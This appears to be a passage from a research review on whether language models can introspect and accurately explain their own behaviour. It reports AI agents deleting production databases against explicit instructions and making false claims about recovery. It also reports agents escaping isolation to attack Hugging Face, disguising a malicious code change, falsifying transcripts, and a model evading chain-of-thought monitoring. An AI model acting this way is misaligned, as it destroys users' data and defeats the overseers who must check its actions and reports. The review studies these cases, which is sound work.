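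Singh and colleagues applied similar reasoning to an experiment by Ji-An and colleagues, in which a model sees sentences labelled according to its own activations and must label new ones. A model could succeed by using the sentences' meaning instead of access to its activations, because many of the sentences described right or wrong conduct, and labels based on activations can follow that difference. When Singh and colleagues derived the labels from a direction in the activations unrelated to the sentences' meaning, the models did little better than always choosing the most common label. For another kind of label, a simple classifier that saw only the input words' initial vectors did about as well as the model.

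Both criticisms apply to ordinary self-explanation. If an assistant can't tell the influence of a sentence in its context from a change to its activations, its sense that something influenced it is weak evidence of what the influence was.

### The parts of the network that produce the report

Macar and colleagues traced detection in Gemma3-27B to two groups of features, which are directions in the network's activity that respond to particular patterns. One group, the gates, promotes the answer "no" by default. The other group, the evidence carriers, lies in earlier layers, shortly after the injection, and responds to disturbances along many directions. When evidence carriers become active, they suppress the gates, which makes "yes" more likely. Different concepts activate different evidence carriers, but these suppress many of the same gates. The model names the concept through largely separate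 mechanisms in later layers.

This arrangement helps explain why models often deny an injection that their intermediate layers register. When Macar and colleagues removed a direction associated with refusing requests, detection rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false alarms rose from 0% to 7.3%. The share of trials in which the model both detected the injection and named the concept rose from 4.6% to 24.1%. But the model got no better at identifying the concepts it detected, naming the right one in 43% of its detections before the change and 38% after.

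They also tested whether the vectors just pointed in a direction that favours "yes". If a single direction were responsible, pushing the activations one way along it would raise the detection rate and pushing the other way would lower it. But for 23.3% of pairs of easily detected concepts, both adding and subtracting the difference between the two vectors triggered detection, so the network must be doing something more complicated than adding up a score for "yes".

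Macar and colleagues found their features with a separately trained approximation of parts of the network, and another language model judged the replies. Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, avoided both. Their September study marked ten tokens in a prompt and injected a concept at one of them, or at none. The model had to give the position or answer "none", and its first output token decided the score. Averaged over six ways of labelling the positions, the results were:

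| Model | Right position after an injection | "None" without an injection |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 54% | 89% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44% | 63% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 66% | 88% |

Guessing among the ten positions would be right 10% of the time. The results in the first column are inflated because the researchers kept only the 300 concepts that each model had located best in earlier trials. The results behind the second column varied widely. When the positions were labeled with digits in shuffled order, Llama correctly answered "none" in only 13% of the runs without an injection.

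Zou and colleagues then replaced the outputs of selected attention heads with outputs from other runs. Sets of 32 middle-layer heads affected whether the model reported a position, while one or two heads in a later layer helped select which position it reported. When the middle-layer outputs came from a run with an injection at one token and the later-layer outputs came from a run with an injection at another, the model usually reported the position from the later heads' run. When the researchers directed the later heads to the wrong token, the model tended to report that token instead. The report therefore depends on internal information, but it is only as accurate as what those few heads retrieve.

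They apply Lindsey's conditions and think a report of an anomaly can meet them, so they don't treat anomaly detection as an alternative to introspection. Singh and colleagues want evidence of a process that represents the model's states as its own, and they argue that Macar and colleagues' circuit could detect anomalies without one. Both sides can accept the same circuit diagrams. For a customer who wants to know why the assistant chose coffee, whether philosophers would call the response of such a detector introspection matters less than the fact that it responds to a mismatch with the context.

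### A benchmark on which models detected nothing

*Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (Ferrara, August 2026) reports a much more negative result. Its benchmark takes items from standard tests, alters part of a model's computation, for example by scaling activations or adding noise, and asks the model whether anything changed. Over more than 78,000 measurements on models with up to 15 billion parameters, no model's answers distinguished real alterations from sham ones, in which nothing was altered.

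The main score, AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen altered run gets a higher detection score than a randomly chosen unaltered one, with ties counted as half. It was about 0.5007, compared with 0.5 for guessing, and Ferrara puts a tight upper limit on any advantage over chance. A simple classifier that read the activations detected the alterations with 95.8% accuracy in one model and 75.0% in another. A version of Qwen2.5-7B trained to report injections got all 200 of its test cases right. Ferrara concludes that the information is present but the model does not express it.

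The paper's headline claim is broader than its best evidence. The tight limit comes from trials on two models, each with about 7 billion parameters. The wider comparison used two items from each of twelve tests, and the paper gives the number of models as eight in some places and nine in others. One of the two main models, Qwen2.5-7B, always gave the same yes-or-no answer. A constant answer scores exactly 0.5 however many trials are run, so more trials tighten the limit without revealing anything new about the model. Its stated confidence did vary, and separated altered runs from sham ones with a score of 0.647.

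With Pearson-Vogel and colleagues' default prompt, the result would also have looked like a failure, since "yes" rose only from 0.2% to 0.3%. Ferrara used a fixed instruction and always took the most likely output, a method that cannot detect such small shifts. The part of the benchmark most like Pearson-Vogel and colleagues' design, in which the alteration ends before the question, had only 22 complete pairs in the two main models. The benchmark therefore shows that small open models don't report such changes when asked this way, but it doesn't show that they can't.

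*All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) found a similar gap with an injected state representing pain. The state changed the model's behaviour, and researchers could still decode it where the model formed its answer. They could also train the model to name the state without error. Without such training, no method of questioning produced more reports than matched controls, except in one case, where the excess was 2.2 percentage points.

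### Which representations can become words

The injection studies leave open how much of a network's ordinary activity a model could report. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for internal representations that make a model more likely to say a particular word, either immediately or later in the text. They measured how a small change in the running total $h_\ell$ at one layer affects the final layer at the same and later positions, then averaged the effect over positions and a thousand prompts:

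$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\,t}}\right], \qquad t' \ge t.$$

Multiplying an activation by this matrix and then applying the model's usual output projection gives a ranked list of words. The averaging matters because a representation might lead to a word in one prompt by accident. If it tends to produce the word across a thousand prompts, it is available to be put into words, in the paper's sense.

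Researchers applied the method to Claude Sonnet 4.5 while it counted to five, after a prompt told it to count and "introspect deeply". The list of words the method produced included "halfway" and "done", though neither appeared in the prompt or the reply. On other prompts, the method picked up a bug in a piece of code and signs that some search results contained a hidden attack.

Only a small set of such representations was strongly active at a time, and most of the network's features lay outside it. When the researchers suppressed the set, the model could still write fluently and understand its input, but it struggled with more complex reasoning. They compare the set to the global workspace proposed in neuroscience, a small selection of brain activity that is widely available for thought and report. They do not claim the model has the brain's architecture, and they say the method is approximate,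 partly because it mainly finds concepts that correspond to a single token.

In the café example, this suggests that the assistant's chance of explaining its answer depends on how the note affected that answer. If the network represented something like "surplus" and used it to choose a drink, that representation might be available for a later explanation. If the note only made the word "coffee" more likely to recur, through the automatic processing that makes up most of the network's computation, the model may have nothing to put into words. Even in the first case, a representation that makes the model likely to say "surplus" doesn't give it the information that the surplus decided the answer.

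### From a disturbance to a reason

Injections are easier to notice than ordinary causes in one respect. A vector for bread doesn't belong in a conversation about something else, and the detectors described above seem to respond to that mismatch. The note about surplus coffee is part of the conversation, so the activations it produces fit their context. An anomaly detector would probably not respond to them, however much the note influenced the answer.

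The questions also differ, since "Do you detect an injected thought?" is about whether a state is present and "Why did you say coffee?" is about what caused an output. An assistant could be right that it had represented the surplus but wrong that this changed its answer. Similarly, Nisbett and Wilson's students remembered the word pairs but did not identify their effect.

One experiment could address both questions. Researchers could remove the note from the café's instructions and inject a vector for surplus stock while the assistant reads "Tea or coffee?", at a strength that makes "coffee" more likely. After the assistant answered, they would remove the vector and ask it why it gave that answer. If its explanations mentioned stock more often than explanations of the same answer without the injection, the stored computation would have influenced them. But the concept might only have affected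 the wording, as the ocean concept did in Lindsey's failed trial. To check this, a second set of runs could inject the vector in a way that leaves the probability of "coffee" unchanged. If the assistant cited the surplus as often in these runs, it would be repeating a word that was active in its cache, and its explanations would not show that it could identify what had caused its answer.

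## Experiments that train models to explain themselves

In ordinary training, nobody compares a model's explanation with what caused its answer, but a researcher can do so by rerunning the model. For the café's assistant, the researcher would delete the note about surplus coffee, record whether the answer changes, and write the result as a sentence, such as "Without the note, the answer would change to tea." Thousands of these sentences make a training set in which every explanation describes a measured effect.

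### The deletion test as training data

Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, a paper first released in November 2025, trained models on data of this kind. They call the deletion test input ablation. If $\mathcal{M}(x)$ is the model's output for the text $x$, and $\tilde{x}$ is the part to remove, the effect is

$$T(\mathcal{M}, x, \tilde{x}) = d\big(\mathcal{M}(x),\ \mathcal{M}(x \setminus \tilde{x})\big),$$

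where $d$ measures the difference between the two outputs. In practice, the researchers recorded whether the most likely answer changed and what the answer was without $\tilde{x}$. They then trained an explainer model to give a high probability to the sentence stating this result. The procedure is the same next-word training that produces imitations of human explanations, except that here the sentences are true of a particular model.

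The questions came from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, and each ended with a randomly chosen hint such as "The answer is B". The explainer received the question and the hint and had to describe how the answer would change without the hint. For Qwen3-8B there were 12,642 training examples and 1,395 test examples, and removing the hint changed the answer in about two thirds of these examples. Before training, Qwen explained its own behaviour completely correctly 8.9% of the time. The rate was low mostly because it described the hint as having no effect. After training, it was right on 83.4% of the new cases.

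The model evidently learned to do something close to the deletion test on itself, without seeing the shortened prompt. It may have helped that the hint came after the question. The model's stored results for the question were therefore the same as they would have been without the hint, and the model could use them to work out its unhinted answer. The café's note, however, comes before the customer's question, so it can affect everything the assistant stores about that question.

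The labels also miss some real influence. Suppose "coffee" has a probability of 0.9 with the note and 0.6 without it. Coffee is the most likely answer either way, so the label would be "unchanged", even though the note made coffee 50% more likely. An assistant trained on such labels would learn to deny influences of this size.

### Explaining itself and explaining another model

Li and colleagues also trained each model to explain the other. The table gives the share of completely correct explanations.

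| Model whose answers needed explaining | Explained by Qwen3-8B | Explained by Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 83.4% | 58.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 56.7% | 63.8% |

Each model explained its own answers better than the other model did, which Li and colleagues take as evidence of privileged access. But Song, Mahowald and Hu's similarity objection to earlier self-prediction studies applies here too, because a copy of Qwen starts with Qwen's knowledge and mistakes, while Llama has to learn them from examples.

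Li and colleagues train a copy of the model to explain the original, which stays fixed, and they score the copy's explanations against the original's answers. The copy's own answers may have changed during training. They acknowledge that this isn't self-explanation in the strictest sense, but they think explaining the existing model is more useful.

Their results on feature descriptions support the similarity objection. The researchers inserted a direction from Llama-3.1-8B's activations into the explainer's input and trained the explainer to describe the text that activates that direction, for example "city names". On new directions, Llama-3.1-8B scored 76.2 out of 100 and Qwen3-8B scored 70.3, but two close relatives of the Llama model scored 77.0 and 77.1. In general, explainers did better when their activations resembled those of the model they explained. Similarity also reduced the amount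 of training data needed. With 0.8% of the training examples, Llama reached 71% of its final score, compared with 35% for Qwen.

In a third task, the explainer predicted what would happen if an activation from one prompt, such as "Rome is the capital of", replaced the corresponding activation in another, such as "Paris is the capital of". Qwen predicted its own outcomes correctly 64.0% of the time, and Llama predicted Qwen's correctly 54.1% of the time. Qwen still scored 59.9% when it was trained without seeing the inserted activation, so it could do most of this task from the prompt and a description of where the change was made.

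### Explanations that follow a change in behaviour

Training a deployed assistant to explain itself may also change its answers, so that the training labels describe its earlier behaviour. In *Introspective Coupling*, Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) examined whether the assistant's explanations then match its earlier or current behaviour.

They took explanation labels from the original Qwen3-8B and never updated them. To limit changes in the model's answers, they added a penalty to the training objective:

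$$\mathcal{L} = \underbrace{-\log p(\text{explanation})}_{\text{match the fixed labels}} + \lambda\, \underbrace{\mathrm{KL}(p_0 \,\|\, p)}_{\text{keep the old answers}},$$

averaged over the training data. The KL term measures how far the model's answer probabilities $p$ have moved from the original probabilities $p_0$, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Some answers changed anyway. Suppose the original model answers A with a hint and B without it, but the trained model answers B both times. The fixed label says that removing the hint changes the answer, which is no longer true.

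On new hint questions, the trained model's explanations matched its current behaviour 88% of the time and the original model's behaviour 78.5% of the time. When the two behaviours called for different explanations, the model gave the one that fitted its current behaviour in 79% of cases. That figure was 82% when the model judged people's conduct in Reddit posts and 63% when it decided whether to refuse a request. In both tasks, the removable text came first, so the model had no stored results from before it to rely on.

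Without the penalty, the explanations instead matched the old behaviour better. Guo and colleagues suggest that the labels must remain mostly true of the model as it changes. In a test with deliberately corrupted labels, explanations followed current behaviour when at least 70% of the labels agreed with it. At 60%, they were inaccurate about both the current and the old behaviour.

Other results fit this account less well. Explanation labels from Llama agreed with Qwen's on only 53% of examples, yet a Qwen model trained entirely on Llama's labels still explained its own current behaviour best, with an accuracy of 69%. Llama's labels differ systematically from Qwen's, which may do less damage than random errors. High learning rates made the model's behaviour drift further and widened the advantage for current behaviour. Guo and colleagues report this as evidence against their hypothesis and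 only partly explain when the effect occurs.

The effect could be useful to developers, who often change a model's behaviour without intending to. When Guo and colleagues mixed in other training data, such as empathetic replies that tend to make models more agreeable, the explanations changed to match the new behaviour without new labels. But they trained and tested each model on one type of removable text, with a fixed form of question. A customer who asks "Why coffee?" doesn't mention the note, so the assistant would first have to identify it as a possible cause.

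### Rewarding a model for mentioning the cause

Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026), in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, trained models to decide whether to mention a particular word from the prompt in an ordinary explanation. One of their examples asks whether Jordan stayed late to finish a colleague's report out of helpfulness or to take credit. The experimenters then insert a word, so that Jordan "secretly" stayed late. A faithful explanation should mention "secretly" if the answer changes from helpfulness to taking credit, and leave it out if the answer stays the same.

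The model earns a reward of 1 when it mentions an influential insertion or omits one that made no difference, and 0 otherwise. The evaluation uses Phi-CCT, the correlation between influence and mention across a dataset. If $a$ influential insertions are mentioned and $b$ are not, and $c$ uninfluential insertions are mentioned and $d$ are not, the correlation is

$$\phi = \frac{ad - bc}{\sqrt{(a+b)(c+d)(a+c)(b+d)}}.$$

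For example, if a model mentions 80 of 100 influential words and 15 of 100 uninfluential ones, $\phi$ is about 0.65. Unlike the acknowledgement rates in the hint studies, this score penalises a model that mentions everything.

Before training, the scores were near zero. For inserted words, reinforcement learning raised them to 0.536 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.404 for Qwen3-8B. For hints such as "My teacher believes the answer is A", Cheah and colleagues report 0.664 and 0.607. They report the same two figures for a different task with the same hints, in which they trained the models to say yes or no when asked whether an insertion had changed their answer, so one of the two pairs may be a mistake.

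On inserted words, the yes-or-no training raised the correlation between the models' verdicts and the truth from −0.013 to 0.537 for Llama and from 0.110 to 0.552 for Qwen. But when asked to explain their answers, these models often said that the word had not affected the decision. Training the models to detect an influence when asked about it directly did not teach them to include it in an explanation.

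The gains from reinforcement learning warrant caution. Cheah and colleagues computed the influence labels once, from the original model, so training may have partly moved the models' decisions towards the labels. The paper also gives conflicting accounts of whether the evaluation used the trained model's decisions or the original model's. If it used the original's, the scores don't show how well the trained models explain themselves. The software detected mentions by looking for forms of the inserted word, so it would presumably have counted a sentence that named "secretly" only to dismiss it.

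In *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* (2025), Joglekar and colleagues at OpenAI used a similar separation of rewards to train GPT-5-Thinking to write a confession after its answer, saying where it had not followed its instructions. The reward for the confession depended only on its honesty, so admitting a fault did not lower the reward for the answer. The model often confessed to faults it had concealed in its answer, such as making up facts or exploiting flaws in a task's scoring, and training made its confessions modestly more honest. However, a model can write an accurate confession by comparing its answer with its instructions, even if it cannot identify what caused the fault.

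### Accurate reports without training on reports

Self-reports can also improve when the training data contains no reports. Plunkett and colleagues had earlier instilled random preferences in GPT-4o and found that training on correct reports made new reports more accurate. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau, 2026) adapted that experiment to open models, whose internals the researchers could examine, and trained them only on choices. The table shows the results for Qwen3-32B, which learned, for example, to choose washing machines for Gregor Samsa.

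| Correlation | After 1,000 training steps | After 3,000 training steps |
|---|---|---|
| Between the model's choices and the intended weights | 0.82 | 0.92 |
| Between the model's reports and its choices (faithfulness) | 0.25 | 0.83 |

The model learned to choose well long before it could describe its choices accurately. This delay may not be typical, because the researchers selected the training settings from a small search that partly rewarded faithfulness. Smaller Qwen models learned to make the choices but not to report them, and the 4B and 8B versions tended to report the opposite of the truth. A 31-billion-parameter Gemma model also learned to report accurately, but without the delay.

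Atkinson and colleagues compared the two checkpoints by switching off the trained additions layer by layer, and found that the later checkpoint relied on preference information five or six layers earlier in the network than the other did. They suggest that the layers that put information into words can use a preference only if the network has already retrieved it. To test this, they trained a 14-billion-parameter model with 40 layers, allowing changes only in the first 10, 15 or 20. Its reports became markedly more accurate than when they trained all the layers. This is good evidence that the location of the information matters, because the researchers controlled the location themselves.

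They also tested whether choices and reports depended on the same parts of the network. For each of 32 new characters, they trained one small addition to the early checkpoint and another to the late one. They then estimated how much each part of the addition contributed to choices and to reports, and compared the two patterns. On a scale where 1 means identical patterns, the similarity averaged 0.34 for the faithful models and 0.08 for the unfaithful ones.

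The scores overlapped too much to classify individual models. Atkinson and colleagues point out that a faithful model with a low score might be a confabulator that happens to be right. The comparison is also confounded, because all the faithful models were built on the late checkpoint and all the unfaithful ones on the early checkpoint. The late checkpoint's longer training could have increased the similarity for reasons other than faithfulness.

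### Outside facts or the model's own workings

These scores do not by themselves show that the models draw on information about their own workings. Training may instead teach them general facts that any observer could learn, such as that models usually follow hints or that people dislike noisy washing machines. The experiments include several controls relevant to this possibility.

The studies by Atkinson and colleagues and by Plunkett and colleagues both use random preferences and separate conversations, so the models' reports can't come from common sense or rereading. With Li and colleagues' hint questions, however, a model that knows the subject can often guess the unhinted answer.

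Guo and colleagues therefore tried nonsense questions, such as which label the "Lomar schema" assigns to a "sorvian crystal". They trained a model on arbitrary answers to these questions, but gave it explanation labels only for the ordinary hint questions. It then explained its behaviour on the nonsense questions correctly 90.5% of the time. A comparison model did no better than chance, but it was a weak baseline because it had never seen the nonsense questions or their answers. In a harder test, using new nonsense questions with no right answers, the trained model still predicted correctly 79.8% of the time how its answer would change without the hint. An observer could learn from examples that the model usually followed the hint, but could not tell from the question which arbitrary answer the model would otherwise have chosen.

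Testing the similarity objection requires a comparison with a nearly identical model. Guo and colleagues took a fresh copy of the original Qwen and trained it on the answers and explanations of the model that had already learned to explain itself. The copy explained that model correctly 78.5% of the time, while the model explained itself correctly 88% of the time. This comes close to a test that could settle the dispute over self-prediction, because the two models have the same design and starting weights, and the copy was trained on examples of the behaviour it had to explain. The copy's explanations also matched its own behaviour better than the behaviour in its training examples. General similarity is therefore not enough to explain the model's advantage in explaining itself, at least for this model and task.

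The most natural reading is that each model works out what it would answer and puts the result into a sentence. In another experiment, Guo and colleagues looked for signs of this in the network by copying activations from one prompt into another. The effects on the answer and on the explanation had a correlation of 0.89, compared with 0.53 in the model trained without the penalty and 0.20 before any explanation training. But these figures concern the answer given with the hint present. For the answer without the hint, which the explanation has to state, the correlation appeared when they copied activations in only one direction between the prompts, and they could not explain why.

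A model that uses its own weights to work out a hypothetical answer does more than repeat outside facts, but it does not trace an answer already given. Li and colleagues and Guo and colleagues asked what would happen if a hint were removed, and Atkinson and colleagues asked about a standing preference. After similar training, the café's assistant could correctly say that it would have answered "tea" without the note, even if someone else had typed "Coffee" into its turn.

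### Whether to train for consistency

Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that developers should make this kind of training a general aim. Standard training scores each reply separately, and some failures don't show up in any single reply. "Coffee" is an acceptable answer, and "because of the flavour" is an acceptable reason. The problem appears only when someone compares them with what the model says once the note is gone. Pres and colleagues therefore propose to score groups of replies together, by maximising

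$$\mathbb{E}\big[\phi(x_1, \ldots, x_n,\ y_1, \ldots, y_n)\big],$$

where the $x_i$ are related inputs, the $y_i$ are the model's replies, and $\phi$ is higher when the replies are more consistent. (This $\phi$ is a scoring function, not the correlation above.) For the café, $\phi$ could be 0 if the stated reason agrees with the deletion test and −1 if it doesn't. They see other failures in the same way, such as contradictory factual claims and answers that shift to please the user, and argue that one set of methods could address them all.

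A model can also become consistent in unhelpful ways, for instance by giving the same answer to everything. To prevent this, Pres and colleagues propose combining the new objective with an ordinary one. They also cite research in which consistency training made purpose-built test models more likely to agree with users.

Pres and colleagues distinguish training that changes a model's descriptions to fit its behaviour from training that changes its behaviour to fit its descriptions. The difference matters for self-explanation because an assistant that credits the flavour could become consistent by learning to ignore the note. Its future explanations would be more accurate, and a customer might prefer the change, but the assistant would be no better at recognising what had influenced it. Researchers can't tell this from an improvement in self-knowledge by the consistency score alone. They also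 need to measure how much the answers have changed, as Guo and colleagues did, or keep the answers fixed during training.

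## Cases in which an explanation was checked against an outside record

Outside the laboratory, people mostly ask a model to explain itself after something has gone wrong, when nobody has planted a cause or prepared a rerun. They can still check the explanation against independent evidence of what happened, such as a log, a backup or a trace of the network's computation. A wrong explanation may result from missing information about the event or a false assumption about the system the model was working in. The model may also name the wrong cause even when all the relevant text was in its context.

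Published cases can't show how often models' explanations are wrong, because people tend to write about failures. An engineer whose coding agent correctly explains why it deleted a file has little reason to post about it. But individual cases show what information the model had when it gave its explanation, which an average over thousands of runs tends to hide.

### An addition and a diagnosis

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. They built an attribution graph, which maps the internal features that contributed to an output and how strongly each one contributed. The network used two routes in parallel. One estimated the sum at about 92, and the other found the last digit with something like a memorised table, in which 6 and 9 give a number ending in 5. The only number within 5 of 92 that ends in 5 is 95, which was the model's answer. When the researchers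 asked how it got that answer, the model replied that it had added the ones to make 15, carried the 1 and then added the tens.

The question came straight after the answer, so the context was complete and the cache held whatever the original computation had left there, but the model still misreported the cause of its answer. The researchers suggest that it learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, and learned to add by a different process. The explanation was partly right, since the network did combine the 6 and the 9 to get the last digit. But it got the tens digit from an estimate of the sum's size, not by carrying a 1.

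The trace is also only an approximation, because it relies on a simplified substitute for parts of the network. In the researchers' tests, this substitute gave the same output as the real model about half the time, so they check their graphs by changing features in the model itself. In a prompt where the model had to predict a year, they replaced the feature for "6 and 9" with one for "9 and 9", and the last digit changed from 5 to 8, as it should.

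*How I stopped being sure LLMs are just making up their internal experience* says this study seemed to support the view that models only simulate human self-description, a view its author came to hold less firmly. One sum is weak evidence for such a general view, and in another example from the same study, the model's explanation was consistent with its internal activity. The model read about a pregnant patient with severe abdominal pain, high blood pressure and raised liver enzymes, and had to choose one more symptom to ask about. It chose visual disturbances, then explained that the case strongly suggested preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy. The prompt never named the condition, but features representing it were active before the model answered. When the researchers suppressed them, the model asked about decreased appetite instead, which fits a different diagnosis.

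So this explanation named a real step in the computation. A doctor who read the prompt could have written the same sentence, and the model may have produced it the same way, without drawing on its earlier states. Nisbett and Wilson's theory of human explanations would account for both examples. The textbook reason happened to match the network's computation in the diagnosis but not in the addition.

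The study's examples of chain of thought were also accurate only some of the time. To find the square root of 0.64, the model computed the square root of 64 as an intermediate step, as it wrote. For the cosine of 23,423, it claimed to have used a calculator, which it didn't have.

### Apologies for advice never given

Janelle Shane, who writes the blog AI Weirdness, asked ChatGPT to account for things it had not done. In a new conversation with no chat history, she complained that it had advised her to plant her radishes too late. ChatGPT apologised and said it had given her generic timing better suited to tomatoes or beans. It also apologised for recommending a giraffe as chief executive and for telling her to trade a cow for three beans. It attributed the cow advice to a possible "subconscious bias toward narrative archetypes".

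The outside record here is the conversation history, which was empty before Shane's complaint. The model must have taken the event from her complaint, and it then added a reason. The giraffe case is weak evidence, since a model might reasonably take the request as a joke and play along. The radish case is better evidence. A model can't check what a user was told last month and may do well to take her word for it, but it could have replied that it had no record of the conversation and so couldn't say how it had reached its advice.

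Shane's demonstration shows that a fluent, specific explanation is no sign that the model has any information about the event. It doesn't support her conclusion that all apologies and self-reflection from chatbots are meaningless, because it removed everything an accurate explanation could have used.

One Useful Thing's *How to Get an AI to Lie to You* describes how ChatGPT, in its early days, seemed to analyse a magazine article when given its web address. ChatGPT couldn't open web pages, so the analysis can't have come from reading the page. It had guessed the topic and tone from the words in the address. The post also describes asking an AI to explain the chess ratings it had invented for fantasy characters, and dismisses the explanations as unconnected to what produced the numbers. That may be right, but nobody had a record of what produced them, so the post's conclusion rests on a general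 view of how language models work.

Sometimes a model's own answers are enough to raise doubts about its explanations. After X suspended the account of Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, in August 2025, Grok gave conflicting explanations for the suspension. The suspension was X's action rather than Grok's output, so even perfect access to its earlier computation would not have revealed the reason. Grok could only guess unless somebody put the reason into its context or it found the reason by searching.

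Random sampling makes such guesses vary. Creative Collaboration's *Why it's a mistake to ask chatbots about their mistakes* (2025) points out that a model may describe its own capabilities slightly differently each time it gets the same prompt. Asking several times is therefore an easy way to expose a guess, but it can't confirm an explanation, because a model could give the same wrong explanation every time, such as the schoolbook account of how it added 36 and 59.

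### The deleted database

In July 2025, the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was building an app with an AI agent from Replit, a platform where users create software by describing what they want. According to Lemkin's company, SaaStr, the agent deleted a live database with 1,206 records of executives and at least 1,196 company profiles. Lemkin had repeatedly told the agent not to change anything, including in eleven warnings in capital letters. When he questioned the agent, it made several statements, which need to be checked separately.

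| The agent's statement | What can check it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| It ran commands without permission | Lemkin's instructions, and Replit's confirmation of the deletion | Correct |
| It had destroyed all versions of the database, so a rollback was impossible | Replit's documentation and the recovered data | False |
| It panicked when its database queries came back empty | No published record | Unknown |

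The claim about the rollback was a factual error about the system. According to Replit's documentation, as quoted by the technology news site The Stack, a rollback also reverses changes to the database. The data still existed, although accounts differ on who recovered it. Fortune (2025) reported that Lemkin did so himself, while an interview with Replit's chief executive, quoted in *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*, credits the company.

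Lemkin called the claim a lie. SaaStr's list of causes includes a more ordinary explanation: the agent had no access to Replit's internal documentation on backups and rollbacks. The agent could learn about the deletion from its conversation, but not what the platform had saved. An agent with perfect knowledge of its own past computation could have made the same mistake. Replit responded by giving the agent the documentation, which should help it answer questions about recovery but not about why it issued a command.

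The panic is the only item in the table that explains why the agent acted. A log might show that an empty query came before the deletion, but not that it made the agent panic. To test the explanation, someone would have had to restore the agent's context and rerun it with a query that returned data. These accounts report no such test, yet Fortune wrote that the agent "admitted" to panicking, and SaaStr used the word, in quotation marks, in its own analysis.

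The conversation also encouraged a confession. Tom's Hardware reports that the agent admitted a "catastrophic error in judgment" when pushed, and Goedecke's *Do not yell at the language model* notes that Lemkin even asked it for a grovelling letter of apology to Replit's support staff. After so many accusations, the agent was likely to produce a contrite account of human weakness whatever had caused the deletion.

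Questioning the agent after the recovery might have been no better. According to the documentation, a rollback reverts the AI's conversation along with everything else, so an agent restored to an earlier checkpoint might have had no text about the deletion to read.

lifeof_jer, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, describes a similar loss in 2026. An agent running Claude Opus 4.6 in the coding tool Cursor deleted a company's live database and its backups in nine seconds. When asked to explain itself, it listed the safety rules it had broken. If the rules and the command were both in its context, it could write that list by comparing them, and the list could be entirely accurate. But it would tell the owner what was wrong with the command, not why the agent had issued it in spite of the rules.

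### What the Hugging Face agents wrote and what they did

In July 2026, agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another began exchanging messages during an OpenAI test of its models' hacking abilities. About 1,200 agents did so, and some 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) compared about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' chains of thought, with more than 70,000 messages and files. They could not question the main model because OpenAI had withdrawn it, so their evidence concerns what agents wrote while they worked, not explanations they gave afterwards.

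One agent misjudged the effect of its own text. It set up the main message board and posted the first message there, and within three hours 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. It reasoned that many agents had discovered messaging at the same time. According to the log, the others found the board after it had posted. The agent could have read its own message in its context, unless one of the occasional resets had removed it, but it couldn't see how the others had arrived. Its conclusion was partly right by accident, because other agents had started a different board about five hours earlier without its knowledge.

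A false belief about the test shaped much of what the agents did. Many had worked out the answer they were supposed to find, but thought it would not count. They had concluded from a paper about the benchmark that a grader would read their transcripts and reject any answer obtained in the wrong way. OpenAI had not set up such a check. The agents' stated reason for continuing was therefore factually wrong, but it probably described their motive accurately, since they spent days on a problem they would have had only if the grader existed. An investigator who compared the reason only with OpenAI's configuration might have dismissed it as made up.

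The agents' behaviour partly tested one stated motive. A coordinating agent said it hoped that Hugging Face's systems were connected to the ones running its own task, and it assigned other agents to look for a link. They found none, and it then seemed to lose interest in the attack, as we would expect if that was its motive. However, its transcript ends shortly afterwards, so it may have run out of budget instead.

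Another agent submitted a malicious change to a private code repository with a description that made it sound harmless. The agent knew what the change was for, so the description was meant to mislead its readers and did not result from missing information or a false belief.

Checking all this against the record was difficult. Wijk and colleagues had too much material to read, so they delegated most of the work to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack. One agent summarised the harmless-sounding description without making clear that the description was deceptive, and a second suggested that the first might have overstated the problem. Another confabulated differences between two sets of transcripts. The transcripts were not fully reliable either, because agents had falsified some entries for their own actions in about 7% of them, though every case the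 investigators found was a small and obvious trial.

### When the reasoning leaves less behind

The investigators could reconstruct motives largely because the agents wrote them down. Agents that planned to falsify the record of their actions discussed the plan openly in their chains of thought, even though a grader with the full transcript could have read those too. Wijk and colleagues aren't sure why, but one of their suggestions is that OpenAI tries not to train on chains of thought, so the agents may have learned to ignore the risk of graders reading them.

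OpenAI has since reported, in its *Safety overview* for GPT-6 Astra, published on 3 September 2026, that Astra can control its chain of thought better than GPT-5.6 Sol and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. In the model card, as quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, OpenAI calls the fall in monitorability (how well an observer can detect a model's behaviour from its reasoning) "substantial".

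Most of the evidence comes from tests in which OpenAI instructed Astra to evade monitoring. OpenAI found no sign that Astra hides messages inside innocent-looking text, and reports that it breaks safety and security restrictions less often than its predecessor. A chain of thought can also be less monitorable without being less faithful, since a short one could be true and still give a monitor little information. But if a model leaves its motives out of its reasoning, investigators have less to compare with any explanation it gives later. They would depend more on logs of its actions, and in the Replit case even a complete log of commands would not have shown whether the empty queries caused the deletion.
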